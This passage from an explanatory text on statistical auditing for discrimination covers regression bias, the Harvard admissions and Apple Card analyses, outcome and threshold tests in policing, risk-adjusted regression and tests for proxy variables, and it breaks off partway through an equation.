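Huang and Hooker ran a similar regression on car insurance quotes in Illinois, controlling for risk and geography. At all 34 insurers, quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in ZIP codes with mostly minority residents than in White ZIP codes of comparable risk. These conditional disparities don't establish that any insurer used race. Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration because they had data on ZIP codes rather than individual customers.

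### When a relevant factor is missing

Suppose a factor Z affects the decision, but the auditor has no record of it. The true equation is D = α + γG + δZ + e, and Z differs between the groups, so that Z = κ + λG + u. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

D = (α + δκ) + (γ + δλ)G + (e + δu)

The auditor who regresses D on G alone therefore estimates γ + δλ instead of γ. The extra term, δλ, is the omitted-variable bias. It equals the missing factor's effect on the decision multiplied by the difference in that factor between the groups. The same bias inflated the weight on district in Rule 2, where the missing variable was group.

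Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $40,000 and considers nothing else. In group 1, 80% of applicants earn that much, and in group 2, 60% do. An auditor without income data finds that group 2's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower. The true γ is zero because the lender doesn't consider group membership. Passing the income cutoff raises the chance of approval from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. Group 2's share of applicants who pass the cutoff is 20 percentage points lower, so λ is −0.2.

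The bias can also hide reliance on the protected attribute. If the lender required an income of $40,000 from group 1 and $50,000 from group 2, and 70% of each group met its own requirement, the auditor without income data would find no gap in approval rates.

Jung and colleagues call this bias "the rule rather than the exception", because an auditor can rarely measure everything that affected a decision. A formula with a fixed list of inputs can't be affected by any other information, so the auditor's main difficulty is getting access to those inputs. A loan officer can react to anything in the file or the applicant's manner. A language model that reads a whole résumé is closer to the loan officer in this respect.

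### When a control removes the gap

Rule 2 leaves a raw gap of 50 points between the groups. But it approves everyone outside district N and nobody inside it, whatever their group, so the group coefficient is exactly zero once the regression controls for district.

An expert for the lender could report the zero, an expert for a rejected applicant could report the 50 points, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The lender treats people from the same district alike, but its use of district leaves group 2 with far fewer approvals. The choice of controls determines which of these facts the regression shows.

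If a fixed rule doesn't receive group and the auditor controls for all its inputs in the right form, the coefficient on group must be zero. Controlling for every input therefore removes omitted-variable bias, but the auditor learns nothing from the coefficient that they couldn't have learned by checking for a group field. The coefficient would also be zero for Rule 3 with the lower cutoff, so the auditor can't use it to detect proxy reliance.

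The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem included-variable bias. In a passage that Jung and colleagues quote, he applies it to *Griggs*, where Duke Power required a high school diploma. A regression of hiring on race that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap. But the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma requirement itself, so a smaller gap would not have justified it.

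The bias can also hide intentional discrimination. Under redlining, lenders refused mortgages to people in minority neighborhoods. Jung and colleagues point out that a regression controlling for neighborhood would find no racial discrimination, even if someone had chosen the neighborhoods in order to exclude the people who lived there.

### Which controls are legitimate

A control should be relevant to the decision-maker's stated purpose. If a lender says it is trying to avoid defaults, the auditor can check whether missed payments predict default within each group. A control can also be only partly relevant. In the lending example, District N adds 2 points of risk, but Rule 2 adds 5.03 points for it. An auditor who includes district in the regression treats its whole effect on approvals as justified, including the part that arises because district stands in for group.

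Ayres suggests keeping such variables in the equation but capping their coefficients at a level the decision-maker can justify. Jung and colleagues find the idea sensible but the caps hard to set and defend. They instead control only for each person's predicted risk. This method, called risk-adjusted regression, requires data on later outcomes such as defaults.

The auditor should also ask who produced the variable. Suppose loan officers score each applicant's "character" from 1 to 5 and then decide on the loan. If they mark down members of group 2, controlling for the score will make the final decisions look even-handed. An outside bureau's credit score is safer because the officers didn't assign it, though it may reflect discrimination from elsewhere. The auditor can check a suspect variable by making it the outcome of a separate regression and seeing whether group predicts it.

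The law can exclude a control that passes both of these checks. Illinois forbids employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes, so an auditor there should not control for ZIP code when measuring a gap in hiring. The choice of controls also depends on the legal claim. For disparate treatment, auditors usually control for every potentially relevant factor except clear proxies for the protected attribute. For disparate impact, the auditor has to leave the challenged practice out of the controls, or the regression will hide its effect.

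These considerations can conflict when a variable contains both useful information and the decision-maker's bias. The results are then suspect whether or not the regression includes that variable.

### The personal rating at Harvard

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* has the fullest court record of such a conflict. The plaintiff, a group opposed to racial preferences, argued among other things that Harvard held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than White ones. People made the decisions, but Harvard recorded hundreds of facts about each applicant and handed over data on more than 150,000 of them from six admission cycles.

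Admissions officers gave each applicant academic, extracurricular, athletic, personal and overall ratings. Both sides left the overall rating out of their admissions models because Harvard acknowledged considering race in it. They disagreed about whether to include the personal rating, which covered qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Excluding recruited athletes, children of alumni and a few other favored groups, 21.3% of White applicants and 17.6% of Asian American applicants got one of the top two personal scores.

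Peter Arcidiacono, a Duke economist and the plaintiff's expert, believed race had influenced the rating and left it out to avoid included-variable bias. David Card, a Berkeley economist and Harvard's expert, kept it in to avoid omitted-variable bias, because it contained information about character and leadership that no other variable captured.

Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, show how the estimate changes as controls are added. Arcidiacono and Kinsler had both worked for the plaintiff in the case, though it did not pay for the paper. Each row of the table keeps the controls from the rows above:

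| Controls added to the model | Asian American coefficient |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.057 |
| Grades and test scores | −0.434 |
| Interactions between race and gender or disadvantage | −0.565 |
| High school and neighborhood | −0.378 |
| Harvard's ratings, except personal and overall | −0.466 |
| Personal rating | −0.330 |

All of these except the first are statistically significant. They come from logistic regression, which suits rare outcomes. It models the odds of admission, so the coefficients aren't percentage points. From the third row on, they apply to men whom Harvard had not labeled disadvantaged. A coefficient of −0.466 means that such a man with a 5% chance of admission would have had a 7.7% chance if Harvard had treated him as White. The estimated penalty was smaller for women.

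The sign changes in the second row because Asian American applicants had stronger academic records. Their raw admission rate was 5.1%, against 4.9% for White applicants, but they outnumbered White applicants by 7,225 to 4,963 in the top tenth on grades and test scores. Comparing raw rates would have missed any penalty that their stronger records offset.

The average penalty for all Asian American applicants in the model was 1.02 percentage points without controlling for the personal rating and 0.54 points after controlling for it. Arcidiacono and colleagues treat the second figure as a plausible lower bound. If race influenced the rating, controlling for the rating leaves out the part of the penalty that Harvard imposed through it.

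### Whether race had influenced the rating

Arcidiacono and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that race influenced Harvard's personal rating. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings even though they were stronger on the recorded characteristics that go with high ones. Adding controls widened this gap but narrowed the racial differences in most other ratings. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, 47% of Black applicants, 30% of White applicants and 22% of Asian American applicants got a high personal rating. The groups ranked in the same order on the overall rating, in which Harvard openly considered race. Alumni interviewers, who usually met the applicants in person, gave high personal scores to White and Asian American applicants about equally often.

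Judge Allison Burroughs of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) accepted that the gap was real. In Arcidiacono's model, the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a high personal rating, compared with 21.6% if race had made no difference. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating. The judge still thought Arcidiacono's model probably overstated the effect of race. The model had no variables for much of what applicants wrote in their essays, and teachers and counselors had also given Asian Americans somewhat weaker recommendations. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, 43% of White students had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans.

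Her point about the other ratings is harder to answer. Asian Americans received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than their recorded characteristics predicted. Arcidiacono attributed this to strengths missing from the data, not to bias in their favor. If missing information can explain a positive coefficient, it might also explain a negative one. His side can reply that the cases differ, because a group with stronger recorded characteristics is likely to be stronger on unrecorded ones too. That is reasonable, but it may not hold for personal qualities, which grades and activities measure poorly.

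The judge concluded that most of the gap probably came from recommendations, high school experiences or real differences between applicants, and that implicit bias might have had a slight effect. She also wrote that the gap had not been fully explained. Her distinction between bias inside the admissions office and bias in the material it received matters for any audit, because a teacher's prejudice can lower an applicant's rating even if the college itself does not treat applicants differently because of race.

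### What the courts made of the two models

The experts also disagreed about which applicants to include. Arcidiacono's preferred model left out recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of staff and applicants on a special-interest list, because Harvard gave them large advantages. Card included them because they made up about 30% of those admitted. The judge agreed with Card, partly because she doubted that Harvard would discriminate against Asian Americans outside these groups but not those within them. Such a pattern could arise, though, because Harvard admitted 86% of recruited athletes, and a slightly lower personal rating could hardly have affected their chances.

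She also preferred Card's separate models for each year and his inclusion of parents' occupations, but adopted Arcidiacono's idea that race might matter differently for disadvantaged applicants. She then considered the combined model with and without the personal rating. The Asian American coefficient was negative in both versions but statistically significant only without the rating. The average effect on the chance of admission was well under one percentage point in both. Based on this and the other evidence, she found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans.

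Economists filed briefs on both sides of the appeal. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) called Card's analysis methodologically sound, though its signers disagreed about using race in admissions. The appeals court upheld the judge's decision in November 2020. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because its open use of race in admissions was unlawful. The Court did not need to decide which regression was right, so the case gives auditors no general rule for handling a control that may itself be biased.

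Looking at both versions, as the judge did, is good practice even for someone who disagrees with her conclusion. Arcidiacono and colleagues warn that if courts simply accept a subjective rating as a control, an employer could penalize a group through the rating and then use it to explain the result. But leaving out every subjective rating would make some legitimate decisions look discriminatory. An auditor can report both estimates and then check the rating itself, for example against scores from reviewers who read the same files without knowing the applicants' race.

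### The Apple Card investigation

New York's investigation of the Apple Card began after a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter in November 2019 that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. The department found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact.

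The investigators also examined individual complaints. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

These findings are useful evidence against the claim that the bank applied a different standard to women. The department had the bank's own underwriting data, so it was less likely than an outside critic to miss an important factor. But it didn't list its controls, publish its coefficients or explain how it determined applicants' sex. Without the coefficients, readers can't tell how large a gap the data could have ruled out.

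The finding is weaker as evidence about disparate impact. If the bank's model did not receive sex and the regression controlled for everything the model used, the gap would have been close to zero for the same reason as under Rule 2. Women could still have received lower limits because the model relied on characteristics that differ between men and women. To assess that, the department would have needed to report the raw gap, identify the inputs that produced it and consider whether the bank could have used something else. The department says it evaluated disparate impact, but readers can't check how from the published account.

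The department acknowledges that lawful credit variables can carry past discrimination into present decisions. Its examples include payday loans, which often appear on a credit report only if the borrower fails to repay. Someone with little access to ordinary banks can therefore damage her credit record with such a loan but seldom improve it. A regression that controls for credit scores treats the resulting difference as legitimate.

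The regression also tested the original accusation only indirectly. Chien and colleagues classify the Apple Card as a case in which an algorithm allegedly used a protected characteristic explicitly. Checking the model's inputs for sex and running an attribute-change test on any such field would test that allegation more directly.

### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Defendants can nearly always say that some unrecorded factor explains a gap. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that factor would have to be to explain it. Jung and colleagues adapt a method that the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. A simple version follows from the formula for omitted-variable bias.

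Suppose that after all reasonable controls, group 2's approval rate is 10 points lower. The lender says its officers preferred applicants with steady jobs, which the files don't record. A missing factor removes the gap if its effect on approval, multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups, equals 10 points. Both quantities apply to people who are already alike on the recorded controls:

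| A steady job raises the chance of approval by | To remove the gap, steady jobs must be more common in group 1 by |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 points |
| 40 points | 25 points |
| 80 points | 12.5 points |

The auditor then has to judge whether such a factor is plausible, often by comparing it with a control already in the data. If leaving out income, the strongest recorded factor, changes the estimated gap by only 4 points, job stability would have to change the gap two and a half times as much, even among people with similar incomes. That makes the lender's explanation harder to believe. A survey of a few hundred applicants could settle the question better than further calculation.

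Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that missing factors are unlikely to overturn their result. Their model fits the admissions decisions well, scoring 0.56 on a measure of fit, compared with about 0.2 in an earlier study of elite colleges. They add that Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded factors, so the missing factors could overturn the result only if Asian Americans were weaker on those.

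The model's good fit doesn't rule out an important missing factor. Adding the personal rating raised the measure of fit only from 0.56 to 0.60, yet it cut the average penalty nearly in half. A variable that differs between the groups can add little to the overall fit and still change the group coefficient substantially. Arcidiacono and colleagues would answer that the personal rating had this effect because it was biased. They may be right, but the model's fit can't establish that, and the penalty they estimate is small enough that a modest missing factor could matter.

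Sensitivity analysis also can't correct for an illegitimate control. If an auditor of Rule 2 controls for district, the estimated gap is zero, so there is no gap for the analysis to test. The auditor would first have to remove district from the regression and test whether the weight Rule 2 gives it is justified.

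## Use later outcomes to test for unequal standards

A regression on past decisions can mislead because the auditor seldom has everything the decision-maker saw. The auditor can also look at what happened afterward, such as whether the borrower repaid, whether the new employee did the job well, or whether a police search found anything. If a lender approves members of one group only when they are exceptionally safe, the borrowers it approves from that group should default less often than its other borrowers.

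### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed this comparison, now called the outcome test. He argued that even if one group is less creditworthy on average, a lender with a single standard should see its approved borrowers from both groups default at the same rate. A lower default rate among approved borrowers from group 2 would suggest that the lender holds group 2 to a stricter standard. For a burden such as a police search, the concern is instead a looser standard. If searches of one group find drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

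The test is easy to run because the auditor needs only each person's group, the decision and, for those selected, the outcome. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) reports that researchers have applied it to lending, hiring, publishing, elections and policing.

But the test can find a double standard where none exists. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is under 10%. In group 1, 80% of applicants have a 2% risk and 20% have a 9% risk. In group 2, the proportions are the other way round. Everyone qualifies, and the default rates are

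Group 1: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.4%

Group 2: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.6%

An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that the lender favors group 2 by accepting riskier borrowers, although the threshold is 10% for both groups. The threshold limits only how risky the riskiest approved borrowers can be, and they have a 9% risk in either group. The default rate averages over all approved borrowers, including those far below the threshold. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

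It can also hide a real double standard. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold for group 2 to 5%, and of the group 2 applicants it still approves, 30% have a 2% risk and 70% have a 4% risk. Their default rate is then 3.4%, the same as group 1's, so the test does not detect the double standard.

An auditor who has the rule's scores can reduce the problem by comparing only people close to the cutoff. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) does this for peer review, using only papers whose scores were closest to the acceptance cutoff.

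### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, estimate the thresholds themselves. They model a traffic stop in three steps:

1. The officer judges the probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. Across drivers, p follows a distribution that depends on the driver's race and the police department.
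2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for drivers of that race.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is therefore P(p ≥ t), and the success rate is the average of p among drivers at or above the threshold, E[p | p ≥ t]. If t is lower for one group, officers are searching that group on weaker evidence. The auditor doesn't need to know what the officer noticed, such as a driver's nervousness, because the distribution of p already reflects those clues.

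However, different thresholds can produce the same search and success rates. In one of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, but they fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well if risk varies more among blue drivers. In the second case, officers apply the lower threshold to blue drivers, even though both rates suggest discrimination against red drivers.

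Simoiu and colleagues therefore have to add assumptions. They studied four racial groups in 100 North Carolina police departments, which makes 400 combinations. The threshold, the average of p and the spread of p are unknown for each combination, so there are 1,200 unknowns but only 800 observed rates. They reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and the spread each combine an effect of race, which is the same in every department, with an effect of the department. They also assume a particular family of curves for p, and pull estimates for departments with few stops toward the state average.

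They applied the test to 4.5 million stops from 2009 to 2014:

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test alone would indicate discrimination against Asian drivers, but their estimated threshold is close to that of White drivers.

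In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of White drivers (16% against 13%), which would suggest bias against White drivers. But the estimated search threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%), which would suggest bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues point out that searches prompted by the sight of suspected contraband were three times as common per stop for Black drivers. Such searches succeed unusually often, so they could raise the overall success rate even if officers searched other Black drivers on weak evidence. They also argue that bias against White drivers would contradict earlier studies, but this is a weaker reason because the test is meant to find out which group officers treat worse.

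Several checks support the main result. When the researchers counted only searches that required probable cause, and left out those probably triggered by a driver's probation, the thresholds were 40% for White drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the thresholds differed little, as expected. But they couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold.

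The threshold test's dependence on assumptions remains a serious weakness. Jung and colleagues, two of whom helped devise the test, acknowledge that the data alone don't determine its results. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, give an example from pedestrian stops in New York. Earlier researchers had run the test separately on stops in daylight and after dark, when officers are less able to see a person's race. The runs used only stops from the hours around dusk, but Yuan and Ye found that the daylight and after-dark results implied very different distributions of risk for the same racial group.

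Their version requires one distribution for both and a threshold that never rises after dark. In a simulation, it detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The comparison favored their version because the simulated data followed its assumptions. An auditor should refit any threshold test under different assumptions and report whether the same group still has the lower threshold.

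### Requiring two comparisons to agree

Gaebler and Goel's simpler remedy is to conclude that a lender discriminates against a group only when that group has both a lower approval rate and a lower default rate among approved borrowers.

The proof requires that, as risk rises, the ratio of group 2 applicants to group 1 applicants either always rises or always falls. Suppose this is true and the lender's standard for group 2 is no stricter than for group 1. If group 2 is safer, the lender will approve at least as large a share of its applicants. If group 2 is riskier, its approved borrowers will default at least as often. Either way, group 2 can't have both a lower approval rate and a lower default rate, so finding both is evidence that the lender holds group 2 to a stricter standard.

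In the example with the 10% threshold, the lender approves everyone in both groups, so the combined test is correctly inconclusive. The red and blue drivers with thresholds of 30% and 25% don't meet the condition, because blue drivers are more common at both high and low risks. The combined test would give the wrong answer for these drivers. The test is least reliable when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other.

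Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. The test indicated discrimination in searches of Black people at 33 agencies and of Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The outcome test alone would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people.

When the two comparisons give conflicting results, the test is inconclusive and a double standard may still exist, as *Bias at the Borderline* notes about peer review. The test also doesn't measure how large a double standard is.

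### Risk-adjusted regression

If the auditor has detailed records on each person, Jung and colleagues' risk-adjusted regression compares people directly at the same level of risk:

1. **Estimate risk.** Fit a model to the people whose outcomes are known, using everything on record, including race and sex. Then predict the risk of everyone, including those the decision-maker didn't select.
2. **Compare decisions at equal estimated risk.** Fit a regression of the decision on group and estimated risk alone.
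3. **Test sensitivity.** Calculate how far the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong because the decision-maker saw something that isn't on record.

Leaving a protected attribute out of the first step can make the estimates wrong for a whole group. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex would overstate women's risk.

For a yes-or-no decision a, the second step uses the equation

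log[P(a = 1) / P(a = 0)] = θ + g(μ)

Here μ is the person's estimated risk, and g allows for different relationships between risk and the decision. The coefficient θ is zero for the comparison group. For any other group, it measures how much the log-odds of the decision differ from the comparison group's among people with the same estimated risk.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Police could frisk someone they had stopped if they suspected a weapon. They frisked 44% of White pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk are its probability divided by the probability of no frisk. Black pedestrians' odds were about 1.7 times those of White pedestrians, or (0.57 / 0.43) / (0.44 / 0.56).

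The researchers estimated risk from frisks in 2008 and 2009, then compared decisions in 2010 and 2011:

| Method | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to White pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 |
| Ordinary regression with nearly all recorded facts | About 1.2 |
| Risk-adjusted regression | About 2 |

The ordinary regression suffered from included-variable bias because it controlled for facts such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but which hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon. In the risk-adjusted regression, such a fact counts only to the extent that it helps predict a weapon. The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because the White pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed, with an average estimated risk of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

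Police might have reason to frisk more readily in some neighborhoods. Controlling for location reduced the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6 but left it at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians.

For the sensitivity test, the researchers assumed that an unrecorded clue tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Both gaps remained, however common the clue was in each group. To check whether this test was severe enough, the researchers removed 20 recorded reasons for stops from artificial data in which they knew the true gap. Allowing for a clue that tripled both odds was enough to account for the resulting error.

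In *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues later replaced the imagined clue with a single number, the average difference between true and estimated risk. The auditor chooses a plausible value and calculates the largest and smallest gaps it allows. Requiring the possible true risks to match each group's observed success rate narrows the range.

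The method works only if both groups include people of similar risk. It would fail for the fictitious lender, where true risks are 4% or 6% in group 1 and 10% or 12% in group 2. Any estimate at equal risk would depend on the shape of the equation rather than on comparisons between people of similar risk.

### When nobody sees the outcome

Under Rule 2, the lender makes no loans in district N and so learns nothing about whether people there would repay. An auditor who estimates risk from the lender's new loans can only guess at the risk in district N. Bail decisions have the same problem, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether the defendant would have returned to court.

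The simple outcome test compares only people who were selected, so it doesn't need these missing outcomes. Risk-adjusted regression does need them, and it assumes that people who weren't selected would, if selected, have had outcomes similar to those of selected people who look the same on file.

Suppose 200 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them all and approves 100, of whom 5 default. The auditor estimates a 5% risk for all 200. But if the officer learned anything useful in the interviews, the 100 refused applicants were riskier. From the records alone, the true rate for the 200 could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 52.5%, if all of them would have.

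*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. If the human saw unrecorded information, the data give only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that people of every kind had some chance of being selected.

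A fixed formula uses only its recorded inputs, so hidden information is less of a concern, but it may refuse every applicant of a certain kind. The lender could learn whether such applicants would repay by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults. For human decisions, researchers sometimes use cases assigned almost at random to strict and lenient officials. The people whom only the lenient officials select are close to the threshold, so their outcomes test the standard more directly.

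Older records don't fully solve the problem either, because loans made before a new rule may not show how applicants would behave under it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers models whose use changes people's later behavior and outcomes.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these methods also depend on an outcome that means the same thing in each group. Suppose an employer holds women to a stricter hiring standard than men, and 90% of the women it hires do well, compared with 80% of the men. If supervisors wrongly rate one in nine of the successful women as unsuccessful, the recorded success rate will be 80% for both groups, and the outcome test won't detect the stricter standard.

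In the best-known example, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and less was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) puts the difference at about $1,800 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

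Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had measures of illness as well as costs. Checking the algorithm against costs alone would not have revealed it, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined where the errors fall. They used artificial patient records that the original researchers had generated from the real ones and made public, and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed 1.36, but the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients.

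Part of this gap arose because the score underestimated the number of conditions in patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, whatever their race, and Black patients were more often in that group. Even within that group, it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more. Modenesi and colleagues then trained two similar models, one to predict costs and one to predict illness. Predicting illness reduced the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions but left a gap of 0.13. The model trained on costs also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and an audit limited to race would have missed this error. These figures describe the artificial records and may differ in the original population.

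The choice of outcome can matter more than the number of people from each group in the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes experiments that either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of their favorable outcomes to unfavorable ones. Changing outcomes led to more discrimination than removing people did, especially when the inputs indicated group membership.

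Before running an outcome test, the auditor should find out who recorded the outcome and whether that person's judgment could favor one group. A record of whether a search found contraband depends less on judgment than a supervisor's rating of an employee does. Even a loan default may partly reflect the lender's conduct, for instance if it charged one group higher interest, which made the loans harder to repay.

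### What unequal thresholds prove about reliance

The fictitious lender's rules show how loosely thresholds and reliance are connected. If defaults match the true risks, its records will be:

| | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Defaults among approved, group 1 | Defaults among approved, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 100% | 30% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Rule 2 | 80% | 30% | 4% | 10% |
| Rule 3 with the 8% cutoff | 80% | 30% | 4% | 10% |

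The outcome test indicates favor to group 2 under every rule, and the combined test is always inconclusive.

Equal thresholds don't rule out disparate treatment. Rule 1 applies the same 10.5% cutoff to accurate predictions for both groups, so even a perfect threshold test would find no double standard, yet the rule uses group directly to make those predictions. Economists call this statistical discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, by contrast, the decision-maker demands stronger evidence for one group than for another. Simoiu and colleagues test only for the taste-based kind, though the law generally also bars police from using race to make more accurate predictions. Under *Manhart*, an employer can't defend Rule 1's use of a protected attribute by showing that it is accurate.

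Under Rule 2, the lender refuses group 1 applicants with a true risk of 6% and approves group 2 applicants with a true risk of 10%. The thresholds for true risk are unequal, even though the rule has no access to group. Rule 3 with the lower cutoff makes the same decisions, and it doesn't use district as a proxy either. Unequal thresholds therefore don't prove direct or proxy reliance.

Jung and colleagues showed the same thing with simulated police stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not on race. Among pedestrians at equal risk of carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for White ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that barely predicted weapons. The researchers therefore treat a risk-adjusted gap as evidence of disparate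 impact, specifically that a practice lacks justification ("business necessity" in employment law), but not as proof of intent.

Unequal thresholds are stronger evidence of disparate treatment when people who can see race make the decisions and the auditor has ruled out legitimate reasons for different standards. With a fixed rule, the auditor can test for direct reliance by changing the group label and checking whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, or if the rule has no such label, unequal thresholds mean the predicted risks are wrong by different amounts for the two groups. The auditor then has to examine the other inputs and the outcome the model was trained to predict.

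## Test whether other variables stand in for the attribute

A rule that never receives group as an input can still rely on it by giving another input extra weight because of which group tends to have it. The fictitious lender's Rule 2 does this with district N and Rule 3 does not, although Rule 3 makes the same decisions with the 8% cutoff. A test for proxy reliance should distinguish these two rules. Several published tests can't, because they measure something related, such as how well the inputs indicate group or whether an input leads to qualified people being misjudged.

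### Why correlation is not enough

Almost any input that helps a lender predict default or an employer predict performance differs somewhat between groups. Address, income, time in a job and field of study, for example, all vary on average with race or sex. A lender that deleted every correlated input would have almost nothing left. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) adds that with enough inputs, one can expect to be able to predict any protected attribute from the whole set. A ban on inputs that jointly predict a protected attribute would therefore rule out most trained models.

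Testing for statistical significance doesn't shorten the list of possible proxies much, because in a large dataset even a trivial correlation is significant. Tschantz notes that inputs can indicate an attribute more or less strongly, and suggests that auditors concentrate on the strongest indicators or on inputs that other evidence suggests are being used as proxies.

An input can also be both a proxy and a real predictor. Living in district N raises the risk of default by 2 percentage points in both groups, so a lender would have reason to use the district even if all its applicants belonged to one group. But the district also indicates which group an applicant belongs to. The auditor therefore needs to know how much of the district's weight comes from its effect on default risk and how much from its link to group, not only whether it is a proxy.

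### Predicting the attribute from the inputs

The simplest test is to train a second model to predict a person's group from the inputs that the decision rule uses. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, which is the probability that the second model gives a randomly chosen member of group 2 a higher score than a randomly chosen member of group 1, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

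The lender's only input under Rule 2 is district. Among pairs with one member from each group, the member of group 2 lives in district N and the member of group 1 lives elsewhere in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. In another 38%, both live in the district or both live outside it, which is a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports the same measure for several standard research data sets. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.93 in data on adults' incomes and almost 1 in chest X-rays. The AUC for predicting race was only 0.68 in a set of employment data.

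A model can reproduce a prejudice against a group only if its inputs distinguish that group from others, so biased training data is a greater risk when the AUC is high. When the researchers relabeled 20% of the high-earning women in the income data as low earners, the model's rate of recognizing high-earning women went from 8 points below its rate for high-earning men to 21 points below. The equivalent change by race in the employment data left the gap at 5 points. The two data sets differ in other ways too, but the effect also weakened when the researchers removed the inputs most closely correlated with the attribute.

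However, this method has a basic flaw as a test for reliance, because it does not involve examining the decision rule. The AUC is 0.75 for Rule 2, for Rule 3, and for a lender that records the district and ignores it. A low AUC is more informative than a high one if the second model is at least as flexible as the rule under audit and uses all the inputs together. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from German credit data in which every applicant who was single and wanted a car loan was a man. An auditor who checked each input separately could miss such a combination.

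### How much of an input's weight is proxy

To measure proxy reliance itself, an auditor can fit the same regression twice, once without group and once with it, and see how far the weight on the suspect input moves. This coefficient-shift test comes from the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. With W as the suspect input, X as the inputs that nobody disputes and G as group, the two regressions are

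risk = μ + φW + γX + e

risk = μ′ + φ′W + κG + γ′X + e′

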